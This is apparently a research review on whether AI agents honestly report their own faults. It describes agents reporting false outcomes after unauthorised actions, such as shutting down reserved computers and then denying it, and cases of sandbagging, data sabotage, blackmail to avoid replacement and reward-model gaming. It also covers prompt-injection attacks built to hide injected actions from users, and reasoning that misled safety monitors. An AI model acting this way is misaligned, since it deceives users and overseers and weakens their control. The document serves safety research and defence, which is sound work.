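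The automated auditor's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had found clear evidence against the other two, but left it out when summarising thousands of transcripts. The comparison was unusually difficult because even the harmless versions misbehaved more than the public model. Still, an audit can miss a behaviour even if the model never denies it.

Hidden behaviours also occur in models that no researcher has tampered with. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, looked for hidden behaviours without asking the models. They trained a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting the model to learn faster if it already had that behaviour. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the unaltered model they were built on.

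The same method detected a habit that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of an adapter's weights on examples of such claims, the behaviour reached 64% of the level that training the whole adapter produced. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in this model. The result shows that ordinary training can leave habits that standard tests miss, but not that it teaches models to deny them.

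Some evidence suggests that ordinary training makes models understate their faults. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models' estimates of their own harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. The study of censored Chinese models may provide a stronger example. Neither study could compare the models with copies from before the relevant training. For most frontier models, only the developer has such a copy.

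## Can an agent be made to leave an action out of its report to the user?

An attacker can sometimes use indirect prompt injection to make an agent take a harmful action and then send the user an ordinary reply that doesn't mention it. The omission is hard to spot because agents leave most of their actions out of their reports anyway.

### From actions to a message

Many agents follow a design called ReAct, which alternates reasoning with action:

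1. The user gives the agent a task.
2. The model writes some reasoning and calls a tool, such as a search of the user's bank transactions.
3. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads.
4. The model reads everything so far and chooses its next step. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until it has no more tools to call.
5. The model writes a final message, which the software shows to the user.

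In the basic design, the user sees only the final message. Most products also let the user open a history of tool calls, but *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that these histories are too long and complex for people to check effectively. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median session had 59 actions, while the median final message made four claims. *SWE-chat* (2026), which introduced this collection of sessions, found that users typically caught errors only when they inspected the agent's output.

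Suppose a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. The agent fetches the transactions, one of which contains a hidden instruction to change the account password. The agent changes the password and adds up the spending, which comes to $1,050. If its reply mentions both the password change and the total, the user can call the bank immediately. If it mentions only the total, the user has a correct answer and no reason to look further. The agent made the same tool calls in both cases, so a test that checks only whether the attack worked would not distinguish them.

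### Covert and overt success

*Will the User Ever Know?* calls the first outcome an overt success and the second a covert success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the sum of the covert success rate (CSR) and the overt success rate (OSR):

ASR = CSR + OSR

All three are shares of all attempts, including the failed ones.

The researchers tested Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. They used 949 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. AgentDojo checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal. GPT-4o then read the user's request, the attacker's goal and the agent's final message, and judged whether the message revealed the attack. A message counted as overt if, for example, it named an account that appeared only in the injected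 instruction, or described an action outside the user's request.

GPT-4o had instructions to choose "covert" if a detail could plausibly belong to the user's own task, which might have inflated the covert rate. But when two people labelled 500 successful attacks, they counted 201 as covert, and GPT-4o counted 198. The similar totals suggest that the instructions didn't inflate the rate much, although they don't show that GPT-4o and the people agreed on which attacks were covert.

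Two attacks on Llama-3.3-70B succeeded about equally often but differed in how often the agent hid the action from the user. ChatInject succeeded on 305 of the 949 pairs, an ASR of 32.1%. The agent's final message hid the action in 25 of these cases and revealed it in 280, for a CSR of 2.6% and an OSR of 29.5%. ICoA, which the researchers designed to stay hidden, succeeded on 308 pairs, and 226 of these successes were covert, a CSR of 23.8%. Comparing only the ASRs would make the two attacks look equally dangerous. On a different benchmark with 544 cases, all 250 of ChatInject's successes were overt, while 161 of ICoA's 213 were covert.

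The labels "overt" and "covert" don't fully capture what a user would notice. In one AgentDojo case, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel, and GPT-4o-mini opened its reply with the recommendation. This counted as overt because the recommendation was in the message, but a user might take it for sincere advice. A covert attack can still leave signs, because it often spoils the user's own task. Qwen3-235B completed about 90% of users' tasks without an attack but only 35% under ICoA. Some users would notice that the answer was wrong, even if they didn't guess why.

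### The last thing the agent did

To find out why some successes stayed hidden, the researchers examined 2,087 successful runs of four older attacks, with no defences in place. After taking the injected action, an agent could either write its final message or return to the user's task first. The agent ended at the injected action in 70.92% of the overt successes and returned to the user's task in 67.70% of the covert ones. The researchers' explanation is that the final message tends to describe whatever the agent did last. In the banking example, the agent would be more likely to mention the new password if it set it after adding up the transactions.

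About 997 of the 2,087 successful attacks were covert, judging by the paper's success rates. If the two percentages count each run once, agents hid the injected action about 68% of the time when they returned to the user's task afterward, and about 29% of the time when they stopped after the injected action. The order of events therefore matters a lot, but there are many exceptions.

A further experiment suggests that the order is a cause and not just a correlate. The researchers altered the older attacks to steer the agent back to the user's task. The CSR rose in all 15 combinations of attack and model, by as much as 23.71 percentage points. The altered attacks also succeeded more often, which explains some of the increase, but not why a larger share of the successes stayed hidden. For ChatInject on Llama-3.3-70B, that share rose from 8% to 70%.

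This can work even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive the user. The agent can summarise its work as usual, while the attacker makes the summary about something else. The researchers tested only ReAct-style agents and single exchanges, so they don't know whether the pattern holds for agents that show users their reasoning. In a longer conversation, the user might also discover the action later.

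### What the defences changed

The researchers tested five defences. The table gives the results for ICoA, averaged over the four models.

| Defence | ASR | CSR | Share of successes that were covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 29.1% | 67% |
| Block tool results that look like injections | 8.9% | 5.9% | 66% |
| Warn the agent to ignore instructions in tool results | 37.9% | 21.1% | 56% |
| Mark where each tool result begins and ends | 44.4% | 29.7% | 67% |
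| Repeat the user's request after each tool result | 28.0% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Block tool calls that don't serve the user's task | 10.1% | 8.9% | 88% |

Two defences stopped most of the attacks: blocking suspicious tool results and blocking tool calls unrelated to the user's task. Marking the tool results didn't help.

The last two defences, repeating the user's request and blocking unrelated tool calls, reduced the number of hidden actions, but the attacks that got through were more likely to be covert. Repeating the request may bring the agent back to the user's task before it writes its final message, which is the pattern that keeps an injected action hidden. Blocking unrelated tool calls may stop more of the attacks that the agent would have reported. Users of these agents would therefore have less reason to expect the final message to reveal an attack that got through.

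### A public competition

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues published a much larger test with stronger models. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains hidden instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The omission is part of the harm because the user may miss the deadline.

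In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges to succeed. The first, a program, checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The second scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the message concealed the attack, and the message needed at least 7 on each. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, two checked only the message, and seven checked only the action, so the 8,648 successful attacks may include some that the user could have noticed.

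Participants successfully attacked every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its message passed the second judge in about 53% of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely took the harmful action, and when it did, its message passed only about 24% of the time. Messages that failed did not necessarily reveal the attack, since they could have failed on another criterion. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that following an injected instruction and satisfying the second judge are at least partly independent.

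These rates don't show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action to trigger, while a real attacker would usually have to guess both. But the rates also include every failed attempt, and an attacker can reuse an attack that works. The organisers reran 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, and these succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Newer models may resist attacks better. When the organisers reran a wider selection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

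### Harmful actions without concealment

Agents can also do serious damage without hiding it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had disclosed three of them in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

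In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic found that the models had behaved recklessly and had often explained away evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to conceal their actions. It made only a preliminary assessment of the fourth case and did not cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes that incident as a series of unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet.

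Although the models didn't conceal their actions, what they said about them was still misleading. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later said that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. When researchers paused the Mythos 5 run and asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm, it acknowledged that they might in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

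Mythos 5's reasoning could also mislead software checking its work. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about half. But in another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the break-in if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it. Anthropic suggests that the harm may have been hard to see from the record alone.

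Other agents have concealed what they did. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) lists several cases, including a test in which a frontier model secretly replaced some of the data in a training run with zeros and reported no errors. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview hid unauthorised edits from the change history. The four incidents therefore don't show that agents reliably report their harmful actions.

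### Taking the list of actions from the log

The software that runs an agent's tools is the safest source for a list of the agent's actions. In the banking example, the app could show "Password changed" under the agent's answer, whatever the agent wrote. The agent could still explain its work, but it would no longer decide which actions the user hears about.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing the log alongside the agent's report and marking any claim about a result that the log doesn't support. In one session, the agent wrote that all tests had passed, although it had never run a test.

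A full log would be too long for most users, but an app could show only the actions that change something important, such as payments, sent messages and deletions. This list might be short. Only 0.3% of the 355,942 actions in the coding sessions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, although the pattern was narrow and would have missed payments and emails.

The user needs to see the log, because showing it to the agent may not be enough. Fayyazi and colleagues studied agents that took unauthorised actions with no attacker involved. In one run, an agent shut down a group of computers that another team had reserved, although it had read that this wasn't allowed. It then asked for permission as if it hadn't acted yet. When this was refused, it reported that it had not shut the computers down.

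Across 1,081 unauthorised actions, the agents' reports were false 70% of the time after a late request of this kind and 8% of the time otherwise. Much of this gap reflects differences between models and tasks, but after accounting for these, false reports were still 2.8 times as common after a late request. Giving the agents an accurate log before they wrote their reports only reduced the rate of false reports after late requests from 80% to 71%. A user who saw the same log with timestamps could tell that the action came before the request.

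*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that every channel through which an agent can act must be logged, because a check based on the log will miss any action the log doesn't record. If an app records emails but not the commands an agent runs, the agent could send a file by command without the user seeing it. The agent must also be unable to edit the log.

Even a complete log doesn't show whose instruction the agent was following. A password change stands out when the user asked only about spending, but "marked one email as read" looks normal when the user asked the agent to check their inbox. The competition's organisers chose harmful actions related to the agent's task, and a user could easily overlook many of these in a log. Catching them may require other evidence, such as signs of an injection in the agent's activations or warnings from agents trained to flag their own misbehaviour.

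## Can models be trained to report honestly under attack?

Researchers have tried several ways of training models to report their own faults. Some methods train the model to admit its faults, either when asked or while it works. Others attach an adapter that makes an already trained model describe what it has learned. Several of these methods did very well in their designers' own tests, but few have been tested against attackers who knew about them.

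### A second output, rewarded only for honesty

Training can teach a model to hide its mistakes, because an answer that only looks right may score as well as one that is right. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get an honest account anyway. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession, which is a second output with three parts:

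- the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, including unstated ones
- an assessment of whether the answer met each of them
- anything that was unclear or required a difficult judgement

During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. So a model that cheated on a test keeps any reward it earned by cheating and gets an extra reward for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a tip line where wrongdoers can collect the reward for turning themselves in.

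The model could also try to deceive the judge that scores its confessions, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually easier. In their example, a coding model has a 10% chance of passing a set of tests honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it gets more reward by cheating. If it could also trick the confession judge half the time by denying that it cheated, it would still do better to confess as long as the judge accepted an honest confession more than half the time. That seems likely, because the model can show exactly how it cheated, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

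The argument depends on rewarding the answer and the confession separately. Suppose each is worth one point and the judge accepts 90% of honest confessions. A model that cheats and confesses earns an average of 0.5 points for the answer and 0.9 for the confession, or 1.4 in total. One that cheats and denies it earns 0.5 for the answer and 0.5 for the denial, or 1.0 in total. If confessing cancelled the point for the answer, the model would earn only 0.9 by confessing and would earn more by lying.

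OpenAI tested the argument with a judge that was easy to fool. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, such as 12 words and then 18, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whatever its real length, and the judge's verdicts on the answers became less accurate during training. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

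This suggests that a developer can train a model to confess honestly without a judge that finds every fault in its answers. The training also doesn't need a record of which answers were sound, so a developer could add confessions to all of a model's reinforcement learning rather than only to a few special exercises.

### What the confessions missed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to make it cheat, scheme, break instructions or invent facts. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That figure includes cases where the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed is higher. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

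Most of the misses came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training. The model already described its good answers accurately before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure.

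The exception was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The instructions said that the developer wouldn't release a model that scored above 50%. In its confessions, the trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out that it was trying to stay below the limit.

A confession may also miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about, which a chain of thought might have revealed. On OpenAI's monitorability tests, monitors often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, although many of these tests are about the influence of hints rather than wrongdoing. But confessions worked even when the model wrote no chain of thought.

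OpenAI designed its tests to make the model misbehave, not to make it lie in its confession. A small independent replication tested whether system prompts could make Qwen3-8B lie in its confessions on the word-counting task. Its confessions were no less honest when the prompt said that its reviewer liked confident answers, or that failed answers would count against its score. But when the prompt told the model to claim full success regardless of the truth, it confessed to only about 3% of its failures, and further training didn't help. Whoever writes the system prompt may therefore be able to falsify the confession, at least in a small model.

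The replication also supports OpenAI's explanation of the misses. Most of the incorrect confessions disappeared when the model had to count the words before confessing.

### From small mistakes to hidden objectives

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a simpler kind of training, which they call self-report fine-tuning. They taught GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes, then tested whether it would also disclose a hidden objective.

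The training data consisted of 385 school-level questions, each used in two short conversations. In one, the model answers correctly, and in the other it answers incorrectly. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. Li and colleagues trained the model on both the answer and the honest reply, so it learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit them.

The researchers tested the model on four tasks that lasted 20 to 150 turns. In each task, the system prompt gave the model a secret objective and told it to keep the objective strictly confidential. For example, while planning a day trip for a user, the model had to send the user's location to an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question about whether it had a hidden objective.

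The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a hidden objective. The trained model almost always did when it had one, and it made false admissions in no more than 1% of the runs where it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. The training generalized much further than Nguyen and colleagues' training on planted replies, which failed even when they asked about authorship in a different way.

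Li and colleagues also gave the model a decoy, an innocent objective it could name if it let slip that it had a secret one. In three of the four tasks, the trained model revealed as much about its real objective as before.

Further experiments tested why such simple training worked. When the researchers trained the model only on the admissions, and not on producing the wrong answers, the benefit largely disappeared. They also used very difficult questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training the model to call those answers false, which was correct, removed most of the benefit. Training it to call them true, as it apparently believed, restored much of it. Honesty seems to generalize when the trained reports match the model's beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong.

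After training, the model completed its secret objectives about as often as before and was just as good at avoiding a monitor's suspicion. It also became less obedient to the system prompt, following it 61% of the time when a user's request conflicted with it, down from 72%. In the main tests, the model had to disobey the system prompt to reveal its objective, so the drop in obedience may explain some of the apparent honesty. Li and colleagues think it probably contributed but was not the main cause.

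The secret objectives were also written in the prompt, where the model could read them. A model that acquired an objective through training might not be able to state it, even if it were honest.

An auditor can avoid the side effects by using the trained model only to answer questions. Li and colleagues had the original GPT-4.1 do the tasks and then questioned the trained version about the transcripts. It detected hidden objectives nearly as well, but it revealed fewer details and was less resistant to decoys.

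### Reporting misbehaviour as it happens

A confession comes only after the model has acted. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool at the moment they covertly misbehave, so that someone could in principle stop them. The researchers call this self-incrimination.

Lee and colleagues recorded agents pursuing secret side tasks in 45 simulated environments. They inserted a call to the reporting tool beside each action that served the side task, then fine-tuned the agents on about 400 pairs of recordings. The training teaches agents a small habit, reporting their own misbehaviour, without trying to change their goals. Lee and colleagues expect this habit to be easier to teach reliably than good values.

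They tested three models in 15 other environments, which involved writing code, administering computers and doing office work. The table shows how often an agent completed a harmful side task without detection.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

After training, GPT-4.1 reported about nine in ten of the side tasks it completed, assuming it completed as many as before. The agents made almost no false reports on harmless tasks.

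Lee and colleagues compared this with a monitor, a separate copy of GPT-4.1 that read what the agent did and flagged up to 5% of harmless runs. The monitor caught fewer attacks overall and missed 38% to 46% of those the agents reported. The agents' reports were most useful when each action looked normal by itself, such as booking an expensive flight. The monitor did as well or better when a single action was suspicious, such as downloading malware.

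An alternative to training an agent to report itself is training it to ignore harmful instructions. When Lee and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1, the model learned to ignore harmless instructions too, and its compliance with ordinary system instructions fell from 97% to 4%.

All the training examples involved agents instructed to misbehave. In a further test, an agent managing a company's email discovered that an executive wanted to replace it, and it could stop this through blackmail or by leaking secrets. Nobody told it to do either. The trained agents reported much of this misbehaviour too, and the results improved as the training set grew.

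Lee and colleagues also tested the defence against an automated attacker that had information about how it worked and could keep rewriting the system prompt. The agents' reports, the monitor, and direct questioning of models trained to admit factual errors each failed in at least one test. Combining the agents' reports with the monitor worked best, because prompts that defeated one usually failed against the other.

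### Introspection adapters

An auditor may need to examine a model that someone else has already trained, perhaps to deny its own behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, developed an adapter that makes such a model describe what it has learned. It works as follows:

1. The researchers start with a base model, which was Llama 3.3 70B in most of their experiments.
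2. They fine-tune many copies, each to have a known behaviour. One copy plays down fire risks, and another adds mistakes when asked to correct spelling. The full collection has 682 copies in eight categories.
3. They train a single adapter on many of these copies together. Whichever copy they attach it to, it should make that copy describe its own behaviour.
4. They use the adapter on copies it hasn't seen, score its descriptions, and train it to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.
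5. An auditor attaches the finished adapter to an unfamiliar model with the same base and asks whether it behaves in any unusual way.

In step 3, training minimises the average of

−log *p*(*y* | *x*; *M* + Δ*ᵢ* + *A*)

where *M* is the base model, Δ*ᵢ* is the fine-tuning that gave copy *i* its behaviour, *A* is the adapter, *x* is a question and *y* is a correct description. Only *A* changes during this training. The questions are general and could apply to any copy, so the adapter has to get its answer from Δ*ᵢ*.

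The adapter seems to bring out information already in the models. On Qwen3-14B, a minimal adapter that acted at a single layer did 69% as well as the full version, which suggests that it added little to the model beyond the ability to report.

Shenoy and colleagues tested the method on the 56 AuditBench models. An AI investigator identified 59% of the behaviours with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The lead may be smaller, because the benchmark's creators had recorded 58.0% in their own tests with batches of text completions. When the researchers questioned the models directly, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56.

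The adapter also detected covert attacks on fine-tuning services, in which a customer uses data that look harmless or unreadable to train a model to answer encrypted harmful requests. The model behaves normally in plain text, so the data and ordinary tests may both fail to reveal the problem. Shenoy and colleagues built nine such models and ran the adapter five times on each, allowing five guesses per run. The adapter identified the behaviour at least once in seven of the nine models, and in 57.8% of runs. It described the models' willingness to help with harmful requests but never mentioned the encryption.

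The results were more mixed on the rebuilt model from the auditing game. With the adapter, the model revealed 16 of its 52 habits, compared with two without it. But it never stated the objective behind those habits, which was to please reward models.

The adapter didn't identify the exact behaviour of the two models that hid their abilities in the UK AI Security Institute's game. However, 33.0% of its answers about them described some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models with different faults. Ten earlier methods had failed to detect the two models reliably.

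### Invented behaviours

The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues found that it tends to attribute some of the behaviours from its training to models that have none of them, especially the base model.

Even without an adapter, a model may admit to things that aren't true. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and training to the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B. The model gave false admissions on four of them, including that it had a hidden objective. Auditors should therefore treat an admission as a lead to investigate.

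In July 2026, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* reported that introspection adapters are also inconsistent. The study tested an adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had hidden behaviours, and asked each model 100 questions, five times each. A question counted as a hit if any of the five answers described the right behaviour. Every question was a hit for a model that inserted French phrases into English replies, but none were for a model that switched entirely to French.

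The result also depended on the fine-tuning settings. When the researchers used different settings to teach a model to insert French phrases, the hit rate fell from 100% to 10%. When the adapter failed, it usually gave a wrong answer rather than no answer. For two of the behaviours, at least 99% of its answers confidently described something the model didn't do.

The study proposes training a separate adapter for each model under audit. The method first takes the difference between the model's activations on its fine-tuning data and on neutral text as a rough pattern for what the model learned. It then trains the adapter to keep this pattern active while the model answers general questions about itself. Another part of the training keeps the model describing the behaviour instead of performing it, so that it mentions its habit of switching to French without switching.

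Across the eight models, the new adapter had an average hit rate of 66%, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. It invented behaviours in 29% of its answers, compared with 59% for the introspection adapter. It could also report behaviour that wasn't in the training data. One model was trained only to give wrong answers to trivia questions but began to say false things more generally. The new adapter often reported this wider habit, and the introspection adapter never did. However, an automated judge classified the reports, and independent raters agreed with its classification for only about 30% of those it said described a wider habit.

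An auditor needs the model's fine-tuning data, or similar data, to use this method. A malicious supplier could refuse to provide it or hand over a harmless substitute. The adapter often names the right behaviour but gives a false account of what triggers it. The study didn't use AuditBench, so it doesn't show how the method performs on models trained to deny their behaviour.

Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found one reason why introspection adapters don't generalise better, which is that they memorise the models they train on. With 520 training models, an adapter's results on AuditBench stopped improving after it had seen each one about 18 times. The remedy is to create extra training models by averaging the weights of two existing ones:

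θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two models, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Models fine-tuned from the same base can usually be combined like this, and the result behaves somewhat like both. The adapter learns to describe the two behaviours together.

On a version of AuditBench built on Qwen3-14B, this raised the share of answers that correctly described the hidden behaviour from about 15% to about 20%, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. The gain was only 0.36 points on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and then received the stronger training against admission.

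None of these tests included an attacker trying to defeat the adapter. *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (2026) found that someone who knows about an introspection adapter can defeat it with little effort.

### A separate honest persona

Training a model to confess changes the weights it uses for its ordinary work, which could make that work worse. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, avoid this by putting an "honest persona" in an adapter that stays off while the main model answers. The software then switches the adapter on, and the persona reviews the answer and passes or fails it. The software removes the review before the conversation continues, so a developer can make the persona as suspicious as they like without influencing the main model.

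To train the persona, Dietz and colleagues gave a model the same task with two system prompts, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault such as flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told which prompt produced each answer and then wrote reviews of the answers. A critic who saw only the answers wouldn't have this information, so the training gave the persona an incentive to use the main model's activations instead of imitating such a critic.

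The main test used the rebuilt auditing-game model, which had never admitted its behaviour when asked the same review questions. With the persona, it rejected 96.6% of the answers that exploited the supposed preferences of reward models and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama model reviewing the same answers caught only 46.1% of the bad ones, so the persona probably wasn't relying only on visible signs in the answers. Some of the persona's reviews named the exact preference that the model had exploited, even though the researchers who built the model had invented these preferences. The persona did equally well when its training left out reward hacking and related topics.

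The false alarms would still matter if bad answers were rare. If one answer in 100 were bad, only about 17% of the answers the persona marked as bad would actually be bad. The persona was also poor at detecting made-up statistics unless its training covered them, perhaps because a model can't always identify when it is making a number up.

Dietz and colleagues used the auditing tool Petri to look for prompts that would produce a harmful answer and still pass the persona's review. In 30 attempts aimed only at the main model, Petri never fooled the persona. When Petri targeted the persona directly, it succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding one sentence to the review instructions protected Qwen3-32B for 50 attempts, but similar changes did not help Gemma-3-27B.

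### Which attackers the methods could stop

| Method | Who must control the weights | What researchers tested | False alarms | Did an attacker know about the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confessions | The developer | GPT-5 Thinking, on tasks that induce misbehaviour | Uncommon, even before training | Only in the small replication, where an order to lie worked |
| Self-report fine-tuning | Anyone who can fine-tune the agent or a copy of it | GPT-4.1, with secret objectives in its prompt | 0–1% | Decoys mostly failed; a similar method was not fully robust in Lee and colleagues' test |
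| Self-incrimination | Anyone who can fine-tune the agent | Three models in 15 environments | Almost none | Yes, and it did not always hold up |
| Introspection adapters | An auditor with the model's weights | AuditBench, covert fine-tuning attacks and two auditing games | High | Yes, and defeating them was cheap |
| Task-specific adapters | An auditor with the model's weights and training data | Seven hidden behaviours and one control | Invented behaviours in 29% of answers | Not tested |
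| Split Personality Training | An auditor or developer with the model's weights | The rebuilt auditing-game model | 4.7% of clean answers | Yes, after about four attempts on average |

Confessions, self-report fine-tuning and self-incrimination all train the honest behaviour into the agent's own weights. Someone who later fine-tunes the agent might remove it, deliberately or by accident. None of the tests in the table measured how long it lasts.

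The tests of self-report fine-tuning and self-incrimination also placed most of the harmful instructions in the system prompt rather than in an email or web page. An agent that mistook an injected instruction for part of its task might not recognise that it had anything to report.

The adapters are better suited to auditing a model that someone else has trained, because the auditor adds the adapter for honest reporting after that training. But customers of a commercial service would have to rely on the developer to run the audit or give an outside auditor access.

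## Which checks do not depend on the model's word?

Even when developers train a model to report honestly, overseers have to rely on the model for the report. Other checks rely on it less. The table lists them from least to most independent, although a more independent check doesn't always catch more.

| Check | Attacks it would catch | Attacks it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questioning | Those whose false reports change with the wording of the question | Those that produce consistent denials |
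| Comparing reports with behaviour | False claims about habits, abilities or reasons for refusing | Backdoors whose trigger the tester doesn't know; most false claims about inner states |
| Probes on activations | Statements the model represents as false; exposure to injected instructions | False statements that the model believes |
| System logs | Omitted or invented actions | Actions outside the log; false confidence or reasons |
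| Random audits | Widespread false reports, if auditors can establish the facts | Attacks that affect only a few cases |
| Outside investigators | False reports that the developer caused; gaps in the other checks | Anything the investigators can't access |

### Asking again

An overseer can ask a model the same question in several ways and check whether its answers agree. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* says this is often enough to find out what a model believes, but not when the model is keeping up a lie, because its answers may agree and all be false.

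Questioning can also produce false admissions. In *Did you lie?*, a June 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B made four on 22 questions. It claimed to have a hidden objective, a goal it wasn't meant to disclose, a hidden goal related to how it was scored, and an objective to do whatever reward models rate highly. The study put the same questions to the rebuilt auditing-game model, which does have a hidden objective.

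Both models answered the most direct questions the same way, yes to having a "hidden objective" and no to having a "secret objective", so an auditor couldn't have told them apart by these answers. The auditing-game model denied eight of the eleven things that were true of it, and claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world, which nobody had given it.

Newer models may be more reliable. When asked about four habits that none of the models had learned, Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to them 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two recent Qwen models. But much of the research on hidden behaviours, including AuditBench, uses Llama 3.3 70B.

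### Comparing words with actions

A model's behaviour can contradict its denial even if the model never admits anything. For *Did you lie?*, researchers trained models to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked one of these models to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". The researchers also trained models to believe the user was a man, and gave both groups indirect tasks that the training hadn't covered. The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B used the hidden belief in their answers or reasoning in 78% of cases.

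*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that the most convincing evidence of deception is an action that contradicts what the deceiver says. Such evidence is easier to find with agents than with chatbots. If a chatbot contradicts itself, that doesn't show which statement it believes.

The tester also has to know what to look for. The translation reveals something only to a person who suspects that the model has a belief about gender. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave differently.

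### Training a lie-detecting probe

A probe looks for signs of a lie in the model's activations instead of its words. Researchers typically build one in four steps:

1. They collect conversations in which a model makes true and false statements, and label each statement as honest or a lie.
2. They run the model on these conversations and record its activations at chosen positions, such as the last few words of an answer.
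3. They train a classifier to predict the label. The simplest kind calculates a score *z* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*.
4. They choose a threshold for *z*, often one that flags only 1% of ordinary conversations.

The hardest part is labeling which replies are lies, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and researchers can't look up a model's beliefs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a common solution. A model judges whether statements are true, with a system prompt that tells it either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. The probe then reads the question and the reply without the system prompt, so it can't simply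 detect the instruction.

Labels can still be wrong. *Did you lie?* examined a dataset that counts certain wrong answers to questions about dangerous science as lies. After an automated check and some manual ones, it estimated that about a third of the questions might have faulty answer keys, so some of the "lies" could be correct answers. A model's own admissions would be poor labels too, because anyone relying on them would have labelled the ordinary Llama as a model with a hidden objective.

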